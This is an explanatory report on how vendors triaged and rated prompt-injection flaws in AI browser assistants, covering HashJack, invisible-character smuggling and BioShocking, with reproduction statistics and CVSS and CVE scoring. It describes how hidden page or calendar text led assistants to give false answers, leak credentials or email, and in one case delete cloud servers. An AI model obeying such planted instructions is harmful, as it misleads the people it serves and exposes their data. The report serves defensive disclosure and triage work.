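### How each company handled the report

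Simonovich wrote to Perplexity on July 30 but couldn't reach anyone. On August 14, he opened a case through Bugcrowd, a company that runs disclosure programs for other companies. Bugcrowd closed it five days later as "Not Applicable" because it couldn't identify a security impact. After Simonovich sent more scenarios on August 21, Bugcrowd reopened the case and marked the flaw as reproducible, but nothing more happened for seven weeks.

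On October 10, Perplexity acknowledged that it had mishandled the report, and the case received a critical rating. Perplexity reported a fix on October 27, before testing was complete. It applied the final version on November 18, which was 111 days after Simonovich's first message.

The rating for Comet therefore rose from no identifiable impact to critical in less than two months, although the flaw hadn't changed. The timeline doesn't show which scenarios Simonovich included at first, so Bugcrowd may have overlooked the data theft or not yet been told about it. According to aicentral, Perplexity also initially found no security impact in CometJacking, another attack that could steal data from services connected to Comet.

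Microsoft handled the report much more smoothly. It acknowledged the report on August 20, the day it arrived, confirmed the flaw on September 12 and reported a fix on October 27, 68 days after the report. Microsoft told Cato in a statement that it had fully resolved the issue and had also looked for similar variants. The timeline gives no severity rating for Copilot, but Microsoft probably rated the flaw important or critical, since it doesn't normally send less severe flaws for a fix.

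Google was the fastest to reproduce the flaw. Its Chrome program received the report on August 23, and an engineer reproduced the behavior two days later. By August 27, Google had given a low severity rating to the way some links in Gemini's answers opened directly instead of going through Google Search. It declined to treat HashJack itself as a vulnerability.

Google directed Simonovich to its Abuse program, where he filed a second report on October 1. On October 3, Google closed it as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and gave it an even lower severity rating. Google's separate AI program opened on October 6, but it probably wouldn't have helped him, since he hadn't shown a data leak or a changed account in Gemini.

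Google also told Simonovich that he could decide when to publish. He waited about seven more weeks, until a week after Perplexity's final fix. Publishing in early October would have exposed Edge and Comet users while Microsoft and Perplexity were still working on fixes.

### Why Google refused

Google's reasons are publicly known mainly through Simonovich, who told Help Net Security that Google doesn't treat control of a model's output, misleading answers or even harmful instructions as security vulnerabilities. Google described the effect as social engineering, or tricking a person instead of breaking into a system. Hurley reports in *‘HashJack’ demo hides malicious instructions in URL* that Google didn't respond to a request for comment from the trade publication IT Brew.

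There is a reasonable case for Google's position. A criminal can also put a fake phone number in an email, and few people would call that a flaw in the email program. The victim still has to call the number or enter a password. Simonovich himself thought widespread attacks were unlikely, because the victim has to open the link and then ask the assistant a question. He still hoped Google would reconsider and provide better defenses.

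The comparison with email is incomplete, however, because HashJack puts the attacker's words in the assistant's own answer, next to a genuine page. People can often avoid phishing by checking that they are on the right website, but that doesn't help here because the website is the right one. Simonovich also stresses that the website's owner and network security tools can't see the fragment, which is true of the browser's request to the website. But the link still has to reach the victim, and if it arrives by email, a mail filter can read the whole address.

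Google may work on a problem even when it refuses to classify an individual report as a vulnerability. In another demonstration of similar harm, hidden text in an email made Gemini warn that an attacker had compromised the user's Gmail password and display a fake support number. Google told Fox News that it was deploying updated safeguards.

### Different definitions or different powers?

The companies may have reached different verdicts because they define a vulnerability differently, or because the flaw was more dangerous in some browsers than in others.

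The assistants' different powers help explain Perplexity's critical rating. Comet could send a user's bank details to a stranger when the user had only asked about a loan. More generally, the security company Varonis found that Comet, Atlas, Copilot in Edge and Brave's Leo carry different levels of risk because they have different degrees of autonomy, according to VPN Central's *Agentic AI browsers open a new path for prompt injection*.

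But differences in what the assistants can do don't explain why Microsoft and Google disagreed. In Simonovich's tests, neither Copilot nor Gemini sent data on its own, and both browsers put an obstacle between the user and a malicious link.

Microsoft's and Google's published rules offer a better explanation of their responses. Microsoft excluded flaws that could harm only the attacker, but HashJack could harm other people. Google's Abuse rules required an attack to change the victim's account or property, and HashJack didn't do that in Gemini.

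Google's treatment of other Gemini flaws fits this explanation. Tenable, a security company, found three flaws in Gemini, two of which could leak a user's saved information. Google patched all three after Tenable reported them, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025). Tenable's attacks also relied on prompt injection, so Google wasn't rejecting reports simply because they involved that technique.

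The companies also agreed more readily about BragJack, an attack in which a malicious browser extension could take over AI assistants in five browser environments. Trent (2026) reported in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that Google and Microsoft issued patches with CVE identifiers and that other vendors paid bounties. An extension that takes over a more privileged part of the browser meets either company's definition of a security problem.

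Still, Microsoft may have fixed the flaw because the repair was easy, so the fix doesn't prove that it has a broader definition. F5, a network security company, recommends removing the fragment from an address before passing it to a model, which should make little difference to most users. If the repair was equally simple for Google, difficulty is unlikely to explain why Google refused.

### What happened after publication

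Google doesn't appear to have announced a fix for HashJack or reopened the report. Simonovich's account lists the problem as unresolved as of November 25, 2025, and records no later change. But Google could have changed what Chrome sends to Gemini in an ordinary update without telling him, so the attack may no longer work.

The different verdicts affected organizations that used several browsers. F5 advised administrators to update Edge and Comet, but to disable Gemini in Chrome through company settings. Employees could then lose a useful assistant because of a problem that Google considered minor.

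The reasons for a low rating can also become outdated. In Simonovich's tests, Gemini in Chrome only wrote text and links. By August 2026, researchers at the security company Zenity could make it delete live servers in a victim's Amazon cloud account. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes the attack, which planted false entries in the browser's history that Gemini later read and treated as genuine. If Gemini still reads fragments, HashJack could now be more serious than it was in 2025, so Google would have a reason to test it again even if its definition of a vulnerability hadn't changed.

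Vendors also disagreed about a range of attacks that Zenity reported to Anthropic, Perplexity, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to CTech, which described Zenity's reports, some companies issued fixes while others called the behavior intended functionality. The attacks differed from browser to browser, so these responses are harder to compare than the responses to HashJack.

Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, partly agrees with the companies that refused. In *PleaseFix* (2026), he calls the powers that browser makers give their assistants "design choices, not vulnerabilities", but he considers those choices dangerous and argues that they undo decades of browser security work. On this view, the companies may be right to call the behavior "intended", but that is a poor reason to leave the product unchanged.

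Fixes can also be too narrow. After Perplexity stopped Comet's assistant from opening files on the user's computer, Zenity bypassed the block twice. A table that records only "fixed" or "refused" would not show whether a fix was narrow or complete.

### Other flaws that divided vendors

Google gave a similar answer in another case at about the same time. Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, tested how AI assistants handle characters in a text that don't appear on the screen. Cyber Security News reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude seemed to remove these characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable.

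In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, Markopoulos, writing as vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation that looked normal to the recipient but contained invisible text. Gemini read that text and reported a false organizer and a different meeting link. The recipient didn't have to accept the invitation for this to work.

FireTail reported the flaw to Google on September 18, 2025. Google took no action because it believed the attack "can only result in social engineering", according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Simonovich relayed the same reasoning, so Google's response to HashJack doesn't look like one employee's mistake.

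Microsoft had fixed an invisible-character flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot by August 2024, according to a news report cited in Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*. But that flaw enabled data theft, so the fix doesn't show how Microsoft would have judged a false meeting organizer. FireTail's case is a weaker comparison than HashJack because the accounts mention a report only to Google. The makers of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude had protection in place but gave no verdict on FireTail's report.

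Amazon treats the problem as something developers should handle. Dranch's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* advises Amazon's cloud customers on defending their own AI applications.

In a third case, the security company LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. After several rounds, the page asked the assistant to fetch login credentials from a private code repository as the last step of the game. All six assistants that LayerX tested did so. LayerX called the technique BioShocking, after a video game.

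LayerX showed the same theft in every product, so differences in what the assistants can do are unlikely to explain the different outcomes. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. LayerX lists Perplexity's case as "Closed / ignored" and Anthropic's as "Patch failed", without explaining either. Three smaller companies didn't respond, which is better evidence of how they handled reports than of how they define a vulnerability.

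| Flaw | Company and product | Reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HashJack | Perplexity, Comet | July 30, 2025 | First closed as not applicable, later rated critical; fixed November 18 |
| HashJack | Microsoft, Copilot in Edge | August 20, 2025 | Fixed October 27 |
| HashJack | Google, Gemini in Chrome | August 23, 2025 | Closed as intended behavior October 3 |
| Invisible characters | Google, Gemini | September 18, 2025 | No action |
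| Invisible characters (earlier data-theft flaw) | Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Date not given | Fixed by August 2024 |
| BioShocking | Perplexity, Comet | October 20, 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| BioShocking | OpenAI, Atlas | October 30, 2025 | Fixed, date not given |
| BioShocking | Fellou, Genspark and Sigma browsers | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| BioShocking | Anthropic, Claude for Chrome | January 26, 2026 | Patch failed |

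Perplexity's two rows show that a company's response to one flaw does not reliably predict its response to the next. LayerX reported BioShocking ten days after Perplexity had admitted mishandling HashJack and that case had been rated critical. BioShocking also exposed private data in Comet, yet LayerX still considered its report closed or ignored when it published its findings. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) covered the findings on June 30, more than eight months after LayerX had contacted Perplexity.

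Resistance to HashJack also did not mean that an assistant was generally safe. Atlas and Claude for Chrome both resisted it but disclosed the credentials in LayerX's test. According to nekuda's *The Agentic Web Summer*, OpenAI has since decided to shut down Atlas and move its browsing functions into ChatGPT and Codex, so future reports about those functions may concern a different product.

### How far to trust the published cases

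Most of these finders work for companies that sell security products and benefit when readers conclude that the built-in protection isn't good enough. Cato ends its account of HashJack with a list of its own products that can limit the damage. FireTail developed a way to detect invisible characters in AI logs, and Zenity invites readers to book a demonstration on the page about its attacks.

This doesn't make their evidence false. Cato's dates and case labels are specific enough for the vendors to dispute, and Microsoft confirmed that it fixed the flaw. The claims about how dangerous an attack would be in practice deserve more caution, because the finders chose the test pages and questions. LayerX's brief outcome labels are also hard to judge without the correspondence behind them.

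The published cases aren't a representative sample of reports either. Researchers seldom write about attacks that failed, and when a vendor refuses to act, researchers are free to publish and have a better headline. FireTail, for example, went public after Google declined to act. If three vendors quietly fix the same flaw, there may be no article. The published cases are therefore no basis for estimating how often vendors disagree. That would require the vendors' own records, including rejected reports that the finders never published.

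## How do triage teams reproduce a flaw and find which products it affects?

Google reproduced HashJack two days after the report arrived. Other flaws in AI features take much longer to reproduce, and some never appear again. Only about one in six of the AI reports Google received in its program's first year led to a fix. Some of the others were out of scope, and Google didn't say in its December 2024 account of that year how many failed because staff couldn't reproduce them.

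When Google's staff can't reproduce an attack, they can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken or the attack rarely works, according to Brown and Jaycox. To find out, a triage team has to recreate the finder's conditions and decide how many attempts are enough.

### Recreating the finder's conditions

An assistant's answer depends on the user's last message, the model and its tuning, and, if the attack takes several turns, the earlier messages.

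| Detail | Why the triage team needs it | Who usually knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Related models may respond differently | Vendor |
| Mode, such as extended thinking | It may change how the same model responds | Finder |
| Surface or access channel | A website, an API and another company's product may use different prompts and code | Finder |
| Location | Different laws may apply, and the vendor may have released a change in only some regions | Finder |
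| Time of the attempt | The vendor may have changed the feature since then | Finder |
| Conversation ID | Engineers can use it to find the recorded exchange | Finder, if the product displays it |

The survey by Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms have no separate fields for these details. One reason is that security researchers want short forms and warned that too many required fields would discourage reporting. Another is that finders often don't know the answers. A browser panel may show the assistant's name but not the model version, so a required field would produce guesses unless it accepted "unknown".

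A conversation ID can replace several fields in a report if the vendor records the model version and settings with each exchange. Microsoft asks for one in Copilot reports. Several developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted something better than a code the finder types in, such as a link the product generates automatically.

During its live event for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft also asked finders how they expected the system to behave. Their answers are useful when the harm isn't obvious from the log. An engineer who reads a hotel summary with a booking link may see nothing wrong until the finder explains that the link should have led to the hotel's own site.

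Triage teams can't use logs that the vendor has deleted, but keeping logs longer also means keeping users' private conversations longer. In 2024 Google planned to look for ways to collect the data needed to reproduce flaws while protecting users' privacy.

Engineers may fail to reproduce a genuine flaw because the product has changed since the finder tested it. Microsoft requires a Copilot flaw to be reproducible on the latest version of the product. That rule is sensible for software on a user's computer, where an old flaw may already have a fix. But a vendor can change an online assistant before an engineer repeats the finder's test, and a flaw that disappears after one change in tuning may return after the next. If the older version is still available, engineers should try the attack on both versions.

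### How many attempts are enough?

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows how many attempts the triage team needs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

| True success rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

An engineer who gives up after ten attempts would miss a one-in-a-hundred flaw about 90% of the time. Making 299 attempts by hand would take days, but a vendor can write a script to run them on its own servers. An outsider may not be able to do this without breaking limits on automated use.

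By the same formula, if an attack fails 60 times in a row on another surface, the team can be 95% confident only that its success rate there is below about 5%, so the surface could still be vulnerable. If the attack worked 1% of the time and 10,000 people asked the assistant to summarize a malicious page, about 100 of them would be affected.

OpenAI's safety bounty requires attacks that hijack a user's agent to work at least half the time, but its announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts. With ten attempts, a triage team could easily reach the wrong conclusion by chance. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would still work at least five times in about 37% of such tests, while one with a true rate of 60% would work fewer than five times in about 17% of them.

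With 50 attempts, these error rates fall to about 10% and 6%. A finder whose attack works roughly half the time should therefore run at least that many and report all the results.

Reporting all results matters because a finder can easily make an attack look more reliable than it is, even without meaning to. If the attack's true success rate is 30%, a batch of ten attempts has about a 15% chance of producing at least five successes. A finder who runs ten batches and reports only the best has about an 80% chance of reporting at least five.

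### Evidence from a public trial

A trial in August 2024 tested one way to prevent such selection. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports in two days. The organizers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could show the panel of reviewers only the failures. In several cases, the reviewers found that the records didn't support the finder's argument.

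The panel fully reviewed only the reports that passed a set of quick checks. It sent most reports back at this first stage, usually because the finder had given one example of a failure the panel already knew about, without showing that the model failed systematically.

To keep participants interested, the panel began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. So many people sent in single jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. This frustrated one security engineer who had relied on them, but after several discussions with the panel he produced stronger evidence. He earned $2,350 of the $7,400 total.

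The panel could coach people in person, which a company with thousands of reports a year can't do. The panel's requirement of a pattern makes sense for harmful answers, since a single one may be a rare accident. But if the vendor's own log shows that hidden text made an assistant send a user's email to a stranger, that one success proves the flaw exists. The team then needs repeated attempts only to estimate how often the attack works and find where else it works.

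### Finding the affected products

Vendors' bounty rules explain what a report should contain, but not how engineers then look for the same flaw in other products. In the HashJack case, for example, Microsoft said it had searched for similar variants but did not say how. The method below is therefore a reconstruction, based on the ordinary practice of changing one thing at a time.

1. Decide what counts as a success before testing, such as an answer that contains the attacker's link. McGregor and colleagues considered a tool for labeling answers by hand the most valuable addition they could make to their system.
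2. Find the original exchange in the logs. Record the model version, the system prompt and the exact text that the model received.
3. Keep the input the same. Use a saved copy of the page and the same question, and start a new conversation each time, so that the assistant's memory of earlier attempts can't affect the result.
4. Test the same page without the planted text. If the assistant still gives the bad answer, the planted text isn't the cause.
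5. Measure the success rate on the surface where the finder saw the attack. If it is 40%, ten failures in a row on another surface are strong evidence of a difference, since that would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time. If it is 1%, the team needs hundreds of attempts.
6. Repeat the test on every other surface that has the feature, including each operating system and account type.
7. Return to the original surface and change one layer at a time, starting with the model version and then moving on to the system prompt, the code that prepares the page, the browser or app, and the account.
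8. Put the results in a table and look for a layer that the affected surfaces share. Then repair only that layer and test all the surfaces again.

Outsiders can do the tests that involve different pages, surfaces and accounts, but seldom those that involve the model or the server code.

Small differences in an attack's success rate between surfaces are often due to chance. If an attack has a true success rate of 50% on two surfaces and the team tries it 20 times on each, the results will differ by four or more successes about 27% of the time. A team that saw 12 successes in the browser and 8 in the phone app would have no good reason to look for separate causes.

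Changing one layer at a time can also fail when there are two independent faults. For example, a browser might send hidden text as though the user had typed it, while a server program separately removes the label that marks the text as outside material. Repairing either fault alone may not stop the attack, so the team might wrongly conclude that neither layer is at fault. If no single change makes a difference, the team should try changing layers in pairs.

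In the DEF CON trial, OLMo ran alongside WildGuard, a model that checks for harmful requests and answers. While reviewing reports, the panel discovered that the organizers had connected the two in an unexpectedly permissive way. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks more likely to work. Participants couldn't see the setting, so they might have blamed either model for a weakness that came partly from the connection between them.

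### Applying the method to the hotel page

Suppose engineers at the company in the hotel example run each test 60 times on all three surfaces and count the answers that contain the link to the fake booking site. The company and the numbers below are invented.

| Test | Browser panel | Phone app | Search page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page without the planted text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original page | 24 | 21 | 0 |
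| Original page, previous model version | 22 | 23 | 0 |
| Original page, correctly labeled as outside material | 4 | 3 | Already labeled |
| Same instruction in visible text | 25 | 22 | 5 |

The page without the planted text never produces the fake link, so the planted text is responsible. The attack works about equally often in the browser and the phone app, and changing the model version makes no clear difference. These results suggest that the flaw is in something the browser and the phone app share but the search page lacks.

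Both affected products use the same server program to prepare web pages, and the logs show that it drops the label marking a page as outside material. When the engineers restore the label, the attack rarely works. The server program is therefore the main cause, and fixing it would protect both products from most of these attacks.

In the last test, the search page's assistant sometimes followed the same instruction when the text was visible, so the page can't be assumed safe. The earlier results were probably zero because the search index discards invisible text before the model receives it. The engineers can confirm this by checking what the index sent.

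Even with a correct label, the model follows the planted instruction in roughly 5% to 8% of attempts on all three surfaces. The company therefore has to list the search page as affected, even though the finder's original page never worked there. Other companies' products that use the same model may be affected too. The engineers can check by sending the labeled text to the model through its API, without any of the company's product code.

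An outsider could have run the tests with the clean page, the original page and the visible text. Those tests would have shown that all three products had a problem, but not that the server program caused most of it.

### AI-written reports in 2026

Triage teams had more reports to test in 2026. In March, Google warned of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" to its open-source program, according to Keverenge. Some reports contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others described real programming errors in code that no attacker could reach. Google began to require stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain less important flaws.

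These measures weren't enough, and Google paused product reports to the program on October 1. Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It still accepts reports about the program's supply chain, and its Cloud program may accept reports of some open-source flaws that affect Cloud products. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

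GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its program open but announced that from July 27 it would limit submissions from researchers without a sufficient record on the HackerOne platform, initially to four at most (GitHub, 2026). It also created a permanent invitation-only tier for people who have reported, for example, one critical flaw or four of medium severity. Members earn at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, compared with $10,000 for everyone else.

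Other companies have suspended their programs because of fabricated reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. It is hard to estimate how much the share of bad reports has grown. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) found that 1,400 of 9,942 public reports on HackerOne (about 14%) were invalid, but public reports probably include relatively few of the worst ones.

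Some of the extra work comes from valid reports. Microsoft (2026) attributes several years of growth in reporting to better automation, more participants and AI use by outside researchers and its own engineers. It paid 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, up from 344 the year before, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). ITPro reported that submissions rose notably in the second half of that year.

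Google's own AI tools have also found many flaws. Keverenge notes that one discovered more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web apps. The makers of GrapheneOS, a phone operating system based on Android, say that AI-discovered flaws have "completely overwhelmed" Google and affected its handling of Android security fixes. That is an outside project's view, but a large number of real flaws could plausibly delay repairs as much as false reports do.

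### Effects on reports about AI features

Google's pause covers its open-source software, so researchers can still report flaws in Gemini to the AI program. But Google has asked them to send open-source findings to its other programs or to a scheme that pays for security improvements, so some of the work may move to other triage teams. SecurityWeek reports that Google is ending some bonuses in its Chrome program, which covers Gemini's browser panel, after a surge in AI-driven submissions.

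Stricter rules can also exclude good reports. An AI researcher with no HackerOne record who filed the same flaw separately for three surfaces would use three of the four submissions GitHub initially allows. One report with a table of results for all three surfaces would be better for both the researcher and GitHub.

GitHub has also narrowed the kinds of AI flaws it will consider. In an earlier post about the growing number of reports, GitHub listed prompt injection through content "the user chose to feed to an AI tool" as the user's responsibility. The hidden text on the hotel page would probably fall under that rule, even if the finder could reproduce the attack reliably.

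GitHub's argument is reasonable when a programmer downloads and runs a stranger's code, because running the code is a decision to trust it. The argument is weaker when someone asks an assistant to summarize a page, because that person hasn't agreed to let the page's author give the assistant orders and can't inspect invisible text. GitHub still wants reports of attacks that bypass a security control without requiring the user to trust malicious content.

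False reports about AI features are especially time-consuming to disprove. An engineer can often disprove an invented flaw in ordinary code by reading the code or running the supplied test. But if someone invents a conversation in which an assistant leaked an email, the engineer may need hundreds of attempts to show that the attack works less than 1% of the time.

A conversation ID makes it much easier to check that a reported exchange happened, because an invented one won't match anything in the vendor's logs. If programs required an ID whenever the product provides one, they could reject many fabricated reports without requiring real attacks to work every time. The finder would still have to show that the recorded exchange caused harm.

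Vendors are also automating parts of triage. Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026) describes new automation that checks the quality and severity of vulnerabilities, while human developers stay involved to maintain correctness. Microsoft doesn't report how many reports the automation handles or how often it makes mistakes. For AI features, the most important figure would be how many real but intermittent flaws it rejects, because a system that tests each report only a few times would miss most of them.

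## How is severity rated, and how is the flaw recorded?

Once a triage team knows which products a flaw affects, it rates the flaw and decides whether to record it publicly. Vendors use their own severity scales to prioritize repairs and, often, to set rewards. Many also publish a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and a CVE identifier so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. A flaw in a shared assistant can receive one identifier and one score even though it is far more dangerous in some products than in others.

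### Microsoft's severity scale for AI

When Microsoft extended its severity scale to AI in 2023, it said that the severity of a manipulated answer depends on how a particular product uses it. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* counts inserting text into a prompt as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes the model's behavior, for instance by making the model perform a completely different task.

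The table shows how Microsoft rated prompt injection as of November 2024.

| What the attacker can do | What the victim has to do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user | Nothing | Critical |
| Steal another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user | Click at least once, or take some other action | Important |
| Influence the model's answer | Makes no difference | Content issue |

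On this scale, one model flaw can receive all three ratings, depending on the product. In the invented hotel page example, the company's search assistant can only write text, so a fake booking link there is a content issue. If the browser panel can read the user's email and send it to a stranger, the flaw is Important, because the user must ask for a summary first. If the company also had an email assistant that read every new message automatically, the flaw would be Critical, because the same hidden text could steal data without any user action.

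The content row is stricter than Microsoft's original approach. In 2023, the company said it would assign higher severity if other users saw the manipulated answer, a rule that might have covered the fake booking link. But the row doesn't reliably predict what Microsoft fixes, since the company fixed HashJack in Copilot even though the attack only changed answers there.

Microsoft's recent ratings don't always match the row on user action either. Microsoft rated CoSnitch, a data-theft flaw in Copilot, Critical even though the victim had to click a link. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes SearchLeak, a one-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft also rated Critical. But STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) shows that a flaw that affected 20 of Microsoft's apps in March 2026 was rated only Important, though it also required user action.

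Microsoft calls the AI scale a guideline and also considers how easy an attack is. It may have relied partly on its scale for online services. On that scale, Microsoft rates flaws by how sensitive the exposed data is and can rate a leak of another customer's data Critical. A finder therefore can't assume that a required click will limit the rating to Important.

Some rows of the AI scale also overlap. Microsoft has a separate row for getting a model to reveal what another user typed, with a maximum rating of Important, even if the victim does nothing. Someone who made a shared assistant leak another user's conversation could argue that the Critical rating for prompt injection fits better.

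### What a CVSS score measures

FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much harm the attack does. Ease of exploitation depends on whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, whether the attacker needs an account or other privileges, and whether a user has to do something. Harm means loss of confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone changes data) or availability (the system stops working).

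Version 4.0 is the latest, but the Copilot records discussed here use version 3.1. That version also asks whether the harm spreads beyond the security boundary of the faulty component, which it calls a change of scope. If it doesn't, the formula for any flaw that causes some harm is:

Score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + 8.22 × *V* × *X* × *P* × *U*

Raters cap the result at 10 and round it up to one decimal place. *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. *V* is 0.85 for an attack over a network, *X* is 0.77 for a simple attack, and *P* is 0.85 for an attacker without an account. *U* is 0.62 if a user has to act and 0.85 otherwise.

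If the hidden hotel text makes the browser panel leak the user's email, the harm part is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The part for ease of exploitation is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84. Together they give a score of 6.5 after rounding up. The same calculation gives different results for the company's other products:

| Surface | Effect of the hidden text | Confidentiality loss | Integrity loss | User action | Score |
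|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Adds a fake link to the answer | None | Low | Required | 4.3 |
| Browser panel | Sends the user's email to the attacker | High | None | Required | 6.5 |
| Automatic email assistant | Sends the user's email to the attacker | High | None | None | 7.5 |

CVSS labels scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, from 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical. These labels don't correspond to Microsoft's ratings. For example, CoSnitch scores 8.8, which is "high" under CVSS, but Microsoft rates it "Critical".

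Two of Microsoft's records show how much these choices matter. Microsoft describes both flaws in almost identical words, as command injection that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26136* (2026) scores the flaw in Microsoft Copilot at 7.5. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24299* scores the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot at 5.3, and exploiting that one requires a more complex attack and some user action. The underlying faults may well be different, but the descriptions alone don't explain why one score is so much lower.

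CVSS has no field for how often an attack works, which is a problem for AI flaws that appear only some of the time. A rater might classify an attack that works one time in a hundred as highly complex. That would lower the browser panel's score from 6.5 to 5.3, although an attacker could make up for the low success rate by planting the text on many pages.

Experts can also score the same flaw differently. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker steal company data by sending an email. According to GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, Microsoft scored it 9.3 and the US government's NVD scored it 7.5. They agreed on how easy the attack was, but only Microsoft counted a change of scope and a small loss of integrity. Counting just the change of scope would raise NVD's score to 8.6, and counting just the loss of integrity would raise it to 8.2.

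The disagreement about scope is likely to recur with other assistants. A leak of the user's mail crosses a boundary if Copilot counts as a separate component, but stays inside the system if Copilot and the mail and files it can read count as one. An assistant's architecture rarely settles the question, since the assistant is useful because it can reach other products' data.

Other rating systems can rank flaws in the opposite order from CVSS. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the technical impact of CVE-2026-24299 as "total", although its CVSS score is 5.3. It rated the technical impact of the flaw in 20 Microsoft apps, which has a CVSS score of 7.1, as only "partial".

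### Scores designed for AI

In *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026), the bounty company Intigriti accepts CVSS for AI flaws that expose data or misuse tools, but not for harmful answers. If a model produces hateful language on demand, no data has leaked and no system has failed. The harm depends on the audience, and Barlow points out that the same output would be much worse in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. She recommends that each customer define its own worst cases and rate harmful answers against them. Intigriti sells help with this, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but the children's book example is fair.

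A severity table written for one customer would make ratings harder to compare. Two integrators that use the same model might rate the same harmful answer differently, and the model supplier would have to decide which rating to act on.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that builds on CVSS. Its 2025 draft for AI agents adds a second score out of 10 for features that can make an attack worse, such as autonomy, memory and access to tools. It averages the two scores, then adjusts the result according to whether attacks are known. This is useful when several products share a model, because a browser assistant that can act alone gets a higher score than a search assistant that only writes text.

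But averaging can also make a serious flaw look milder. If an assistant scored 5 for its agent features, averaging would lower EchoLeak's 9.3 to about 7.2 before the adjustment, even though the stolen data would be just as sensitive. The formula may also count the same danger twice, since an assistant's access to tools already affects the harm that CVSS measures. Barlow's objection to universal scores also applies here. She notes that a bank and an entertainment app could have the same flaw with the same score but face very different consequences.

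### Who assigns a CVE identifier?

Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) counted more than 530 of them in August 2026. Many are vendors that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products, as Microsoft does for Copilot. Others are researchers, coordinators or bounty platforms.

The authority whose scope fits best, often the vendor, has the right to decide first whether a flaw is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, limit this right once the flaw is public. If the authority declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization has to decide, and if it finds a vulnerability, it directs another authority to assign the identifier. Under these rules, a refusal like Google's in the HashJack case would not by itself prevent a published flaw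 from getting an identifier. If the flaw isn't public yet and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to use the program's dispute process.

An authority cannot refuse an identifier solely because the product is an AI system or runs in the cloud. It also cannot assign one to a flaw that nobody intends to make public. The rules recommend publishing a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if people outside the vendor need to act or assess their risk. A vendor that quietly repairs an assistant on its own servers may decide that neither condition applies, in which case the flaw never enters the catalog.

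Microsoft publishes records for some flaws that it has already fixed on its servers. Its CoSnitch record told users that they didn't need to do anything and that the identifier was meant to "provide further transparency". The EchoLeak record has a tag for services that run only on the vendor's computers, and a dash instead of a version number. The dash is reasonable for a service with no version that customers can check, but outsiders can't tell from the record which model or system prompt was in use.

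Under one rule, authorities should not normally treat the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection method as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault. A filter that catches most malicious prompts seems to be an imperfect method of this kind, so bypassing it may not qualify for an identifier. If the attack then makes the assistant leak private email, the finder has a much better case for one, because the leak is itself a security impact.

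### One identifier or several?

The number of identifiers depends mainly on whether vendors can fix the problems independently and whether the products share the faulty code. Products that share the faulty code must share one identifier, but if two products contain separate code with the same mistake, each should have its own.

The flaw CVE-2026-26133 affected 20 Microsoft apps, including Edge, Outlook, Teams and Word on phones (GCVE, 2026). Microsoft assigned it one identifier and one severity score of 7.1, but listed a separate fixed version for each app. Microsoft's bounty rules allow separate awards when several products each need their own repair, so the number of awards can differ from the number of identifiers.

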